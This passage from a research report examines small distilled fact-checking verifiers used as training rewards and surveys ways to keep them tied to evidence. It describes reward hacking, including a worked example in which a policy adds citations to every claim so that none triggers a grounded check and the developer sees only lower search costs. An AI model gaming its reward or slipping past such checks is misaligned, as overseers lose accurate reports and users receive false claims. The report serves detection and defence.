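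The questions should cover well-known facts, obscure subjects and events after the students' training cutoff. Results should be separate for each group, because good results on well-known facts could hide failures on the other two. Counting citations, hedges and exact dates at each check would show which cues the policy had learned. If the gap stayed small on obscure subjects and recent events even after long training, that would be strong evidence that the concern about surface cues is exaggerated.

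The extra checking would take little time compared with the training. Ten checks of 500 answers each come to 5,000 answers per policy, which would take about seven hours at the speed of Chen and colleagues' verifier (under five seconds per answer).

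## Tests of ways to keep or restore the link to evidence

Until someone runs that comparison, the best guidance comes from tests of individual remedies. Developers can give the student the evidence, change its training data so that cues stop predicting verdicts, send some claims back to the grounded verifier, or audit the policy's answers during training. Hardly any of these tests involved training a policy against a student distilled from a fact-checker, so the case for each remedy is partly inference.

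### Students that receive the evidence

A developer can save money by using a small student model as the judge while still paying for search. An early example is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024. It is a small model that predicts whether a document supports a given sentence. VeriFastScore does much the same for a whole answer and a set of search results. Its scores for individual answers correlate at 0.80 with those of the slower pipeline it learned from, and it is about 6.6 times as fast.

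If the policy itself searches before it answers, a verifier can use the retrieved passages as evidence without an extra search. VERITAS, the training method in *Beyond Correctness*, does this. Its 14-billion-parameter student receives the passages an agent retrieved and the reasoning the agent wrote next, and predicts whether the reasoning properly uses the passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 examples, and the student matched about 90 percent of the labels in the held-out part. One of the researchers also labelled 100 examples by hand. The student agreed with 91 of those labels and Claude with 85, so the student seems to have lost little accuracy by being smaller than its teacher.

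The policy's reward was mostly for correct answers, with a small bonus based on the student's score. Across seven sets of questions, the average faithfulness score rose from 0.608 to 0.697, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 43.1 to 44.7 percent. The student that supplied the bonus also computed the faithfulness scores, so the smaller rise in correct answers is more trustworthy. In another run, where the bonus applied from the first step instead of phasing in later, faithfulness reached 0.766, but only 43.3 percent of answers were correct. *Beyond Correctness* describes this as reward hacking. The policy might instead have become more faithful to its passages while getting worse at finding the answer, and the student's scores can't show which happened.

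VERITAS rewards reasoning that follows from the retrieved passages, whether or not those passages are right. The agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so reasoning that accurately repeated a mayor's name from that copy would score well today even if the city now has a different mayor.

For a policy that doesn't search, a developer can collect the evidence before training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) ran a web search for each training question, using a reference answer as the query, and stored up to ten pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant excerpts from those pages for each new answer. A 32-billion-parameter model compared the whole answer with the excerpts and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This model was a prompted judge rather than a distilled student, but a student could replace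 it.

The method reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers by Qwen3-8B from 61.9 to 37.5 percent, as measured by different models with their own evidence. In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy had mostly learned to leave out claims it was likely to get wrong. Chen, Asai and colleagues also trained a policy on a language model's ratings of general quality, and its share of incorrect claims rose to 65.4 percent. Those ratings covered more than factual accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evidence.

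Stored pages can't expose an invented detail that they don't cover. If a policy invents a birth year for an obscure abbot and none of the ten pages mentions his birth, the answer still earns a reward of 1. The pages came from a search for the reference answer, so they are likely to cover what it says but may not cover what a policy makes up. Chen, Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the stored pages may not contain everything relevant. Long training could lead a policy to produce more details that no stored page mentions, much as it could lead one to favour subjects that an evidence-blind student knows nothing about.

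Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs*, also search in advance but store facts instead of pages. Their pipeline searches repeatedly for passages relevant to a question, discards any from the wrong period, and extracts short statements that a good answer should contain. It labels each statement "vital" (weight 1) or "okay" (weight 0.5). A four-billion-parameter student then judges which statements an answer contains, and the answer's score is the weighted share of statements present. On one test set, the student had an average F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the same model before this training and 0.74 for a model with 235 billion parameters.

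Suppose the list for Magna Carta has two vital facts, that John granted it in June 1215 and that the Pope annulled it that August, and one "okay" fact, that the next king's government reissued it in 1216. The reply quoted at the start of the report contains only the first of these facts, so it scores 1/2.5, or 0.4. Its false claim that the charter stayed in force until John's death doesn't lower the score. An answer with all three facts and ten invented claims would score 1. This student measures how complete an answer is, so a developer would still need another check for false claims. Building the list takes one to two hours per question, but it can be reused to score every later answer to that question. Ma and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with the student.

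### Whether the student uses the evidence

A student that receives evidence can still learn to ignore it. If a claim's wording alone gives it a 95 percent chance of passing, a student that relies on the wording has an average squared error of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, and reading the evidence can't reduce the error by more than that. For a claim with an even chance, the possible reduction is 0.25, more than five times as much. The better cues predict the verdicts in the training data, the less the student gains by learning the harder skill of comparing claims with evidence. This may be why the models that Schuster and colleagues tested made so little use of their evidence.

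Chen, Asai and colleagues found a related problem in training when one version of their method used a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no reward. The verifier and the kind of evidence it received were the same, but the policy learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles of answer. The yes-or-no reward may have held up better because it gives no partial credit for style.

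An evidence swap directly tests whether the student uses the page. The developer keeps the claim fixed, changes the page to state the opposite, and measures how far the score falls. If the student doesn't use the page, two further changes help identify what it relies on instead. The table shows how the score should respond in three cases where the student relies on only one thing.

| Change | Student that uses the page | Student that relies on wording | Student that relies on stored facts |
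|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the page to contradict the claim | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Add a citation to the claim | Stays the same | Rises | Stays the same |
| Put the same wrong date in a famous claim and its page | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |

Real students will rely partly on evidence and partly on surface cues, so the sizes of the changes matter. A student whose score falls by 0.70 when the page changes and rises by 0.02 when a citation is added is mostly checking the evidence. Changing the page is most informative when the subject is obscure or invented, because stored facts can't then affect the score. If the score barely moves when a page about a famous event is altered, that may be reasonable, since a page that contradicts everything else on record is often wrong. But a student that favors stored facts over the page would also reject a correct report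 of a new mayor.

Developers can also make the training reward depend on the evidence. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained small models to search for evidence, give a verdict and cite the passages that justify it. The reward was

2wL + E + F,

where L is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, E measures the overlap between the cited passages and those that human annotators had chosen, and F is 1 if the output has the right format. The weight w is 1 if the model cites all the chosen passages, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. A correct guess without evidence therefore earns only the point for format. The rule makes an exception for "not enough info" verdicts, which earn the full 2 points without any evidence.

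Without the weight w, the share of answers in which the Qwen model cited all the required passages dropped sharply after about 60 training steps, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the model had found a shortcut. The share partly recovered later but stayed below that of the model trained with the full rule. After training with the full rule, the Qwen model gave the right verdict for 69.6 percent of FEVER claims, up from 62.8 percent. The share with both the right verdict and exactly the right passages rose much more, from 19.0 to 49.1 percent.

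A developer who distils a grounded verifier could apply a similar rule by recording which page decided each verdict. But the student could still judge a claim by its wording and then find passages on the same topic to cite. Correct citations don't rule this out, so the developer would still need to test the student by swapping the evidence.

### Matched pairs in the training data

Evidence swaps can be used for training as well as testing. If each claim appears with both a supporting and a contrary page, as in the test by Schuster and colleagues, the student can improve only by using the page. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay built such a dataset, VitaminC, in 2021, mainly from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. It pairs claims with nearly identical passages, only one of which supports the claim. Training on it improved accuracy by 10 percent on fact-checking tests designed to defeat shortcuts.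 This result directly supports the method for factual claims, but only for models that receive the evidence.

An evidence-blind student has no page to swap, so its matched pairs have to change the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs to train reward models on preferences. A language model lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites the answer to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

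To discourage reliance on cues, Srivastava and colleagues also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label the result a tie. The loss on these pairs is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability. The loss is smallest when Δ is zero. This avoids having to list the cues in advance, because any difference in style between the two answers counts for nothing when neither answers the question.

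On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the best version chose the better answer 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for the strongest earlier method. It also did better on 21 of 23 sets of altered texts, which included paraphrases and irrelevant additions. But it still lost 19.8 percent of its accuracy on the altered texts, only slightly less than the 21.5 percent the earlier method lost.

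These tests covered chat, safety and reasoning, but not checking claims against evidence. The ties also wouldn't suit a fact-checker, because training it to score two irrelevant answers equally would teach it to overlook errors. For example, two answers about Magna Carta are equally useless to someone who asked how to bake bread, but one may contain more false claims. For a distilled verifier, a tie should instead pair two versions of one claim that differ only in a cue, such as a citation.

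In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model instead of the data. Their model splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one. Training limits how much information the scored part can hold and removes anything that predicts the reward from the unscored part. The aim is to confine cues such as length to the unscored part.

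To test this, they planted a cue by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of the preferred answers in the training data and 20 percent of the rejected ones. They then added it to test answers regardless of quality. Accuracy on test data from the same source fell by 11.4 percentage points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 for the split one.

It isn't clear why the split would keep out such a cue. The phrase predicted the label in training, so using it would lower the loss. Removing reward information from the other part should, if anything, push the phrase into the part that sets the score. The limit on information may explain the result, since an earlier method that had such a limit but no split lost only 4.0 points. A cue that predicted verdicts more strongly might still get through.

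The closest test to fact-checking was TruthfulQA, where the split model chose the better answer 66.2 percent of the time and the standard model 58.5 percent. Neither model was given evidence. The planted phrase lowered the standard model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so we can learn little from this test about whether the split protects factual judgements from cues.

Even a perfect version of these methods can't supply missing facts. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, suppose the student trains on every claim both with and without a citation, with the same verdict for both versions. The citation then doesn't help predict the verdict, and the best score for every claim, true or false, is 0.75. A policy no longer gains anything by adding citations, but it also learns nothing about the facts, because Group Relative Policy Optimization makes no update when scores are equal.

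### Sending some claims to the grounded verifier

One compromise is to use the grounded verifier less by letting the student score most claims and send on only the difficult ones. The obvious rule is to search when the student is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues' verifier learned to do this with good results, but no policy was being trained against it, so training wasn't shifting the claims towards ones it would misjudge.

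Training can defeat this rule if the policy learns to add a cue that raises scores above the range that triggers a search. Suppose the developer sends every claim that scores between 0.2 and 0.8 to a grounded verifier that makes no errors. At first, the 500 claims without citations score 0.60, so the grounded verifier searches for evidence on all of them and finds that 300 are true. The 500 claims with citations keep their score of 0.90. The average reward is (300 + 450)/1,000, or 0.75, which matches the share of claims that are true. Once the policy adds citations to the other 500 claims, every claim scores 0.90 and none triggers a search. The average reward rises to 0.90, as it did without the rule, and the developer sees only that the search bill has fallen to zero.

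The student stays confident because cited claims usually passed in its training data. Confidence can also mislead when no policy is exploiting it. He et al. compared their models' confidence with their accuracy. More confident "support" and "refute" verdicts were right more often, but more confident "not enough info" verdicts were right less often, even though detecting missing evidence matters most for those claims.

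A better trigger for searching would depend on something the policy can't change, such as the topic of the question. The developer could sort the questions before training and always search for evidence on those about office-holders, prices, records and recent events. The date of an event in the answer would be a less reliable trigger, because the policy can leave it out and a changed fact often has no date. If the sorted-out questions accounted for 10 percent of the claims, checking them would take about 10 percent as many searches as checking everything. This wouldn't help with claims about obscure but unchanging subjects, which the student may know just as little about.

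It also helps to know which of the simpler checker's verdicts are unreliable. Ma and colleagues compared short answers with a reference by exact match, which often rejects correct answers that are worded differently. They sent only the rejected answers to their student model, and F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 when they used the 235-billion-parameter model instead.

When a policy is being trained on the student's scores, the most important errors are false claims that score high, because the policy learns to produce them. This suggests searching for evidence on the claims in high-scoring answers, even when the student is confident. Checking only the best of every eight answers would avoid seven eighths of the searches, but it would give less protection, because if the best answer failed, the second best would often have the same fault and still earn its inflated score.

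### Auditing the policy's current answers

An audit doesn't correct individual rewards, but it can reveal that the scores have drifted from the truth. Suppose a policy has learned to cite everything, so the student's average score is 0.90 while 75 percent of the claims are true. The developer sends 200 independently sampled claims to a grounded verifier that makes no errors. The standard error of the share that passes is

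√(0.75 × 0.25/200) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. The sample would usually show a share between 0.69 and 0.81, so the gap of 0.15 is almost five standard errors and very hard to miss. A gap of 0.03 would take a larger sample. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 requires 1,875 claims.

Independent sampling matters because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the 200 claims come from ten answers with 20 claims each, and the correlation between claims in the same answer is 0.2. The variance is then 4.8 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.2), so the sample is only as precise as about 42 independent claims, and the standard error rises to almost 7 points. Taking one claim from each of 200 answers avoids this. An overall sample can also miss a failure on a small group of claims. If a tenth of the claims are about recent events, a sample of 200 will include only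 about 20 of them, and the standard error for that group will be nearly 10 points. A developer worried about recent events should sample those claims separately.

These checks are inexpensive. In the run by Prasad and colleagues, search fees for grading every reply would have been $344,064, so grading a 1 percent sample would have cost about $3,441. That sample would contain about 98,000 replies, or about 328 for each of the 300 training steps included in the cost, which is enough for a new estimate at every step. At the same price per search, a single audit of 200 claims with one search each would cost $7.

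The sample has to come from the policy's current outputs. On the original 1,000 claims, the student's average score and the truth rate are both still 0.75, so an audit of those claims would find no gap, however many citations the policy had since learned to add. The VERITAS student's agreement with another model varied between policies. *Beyond Correctness* compared the student's judgements with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than the student's teacher. On one set of questions, their judgements matched on 88 percent of the reasoning steps from a standard search agent, but on only 73 percent of those from a version of that agent trained with an extra reward for correct formatting. The student rated 34 percent of the second agent's steps as faithful, while Claude rated 24 percent as faithful.

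After finding a gap, the developer could stop training, return to an earlier version of the policy, or retrain the student on verdicts from the audited claims. Retraining would lower the student's score for cited claims to 0.75 and remove the reward for adding citations, whereas subtracting 0.15 from every score would leave the updates unchanged under Group Relative Policy Optimization. After the student is retrained, the policy might learn to exploit another cue, so the developer would have to keep auditing.

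The audit also inherits the grounded verifier's errors. Suppose the verifier passes every true claim but also 60 percent of false ones, which is within the range that Zheng and colleagues found for search-based systems. Of every 100 cited claims in the training data, it would pass the 90 true ones and six of the ten false ones, so a student trained on its verdicts would learn to score cited claims at 0.96. Once the policy cites everything, the student's average score would be 0.96. Only 75 percent of the claims would then be true, but the verifier would pass 90 percent of them in an audit. The audit would therefore show a gap of 0.06 between the student's average score and the share of true claims, when the real gap is 0.21.

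Larger samples from the same verifier would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. But a person who checked 50 of the audited claims by hand could expect to find seven or eight false ones that the verifier had passed.
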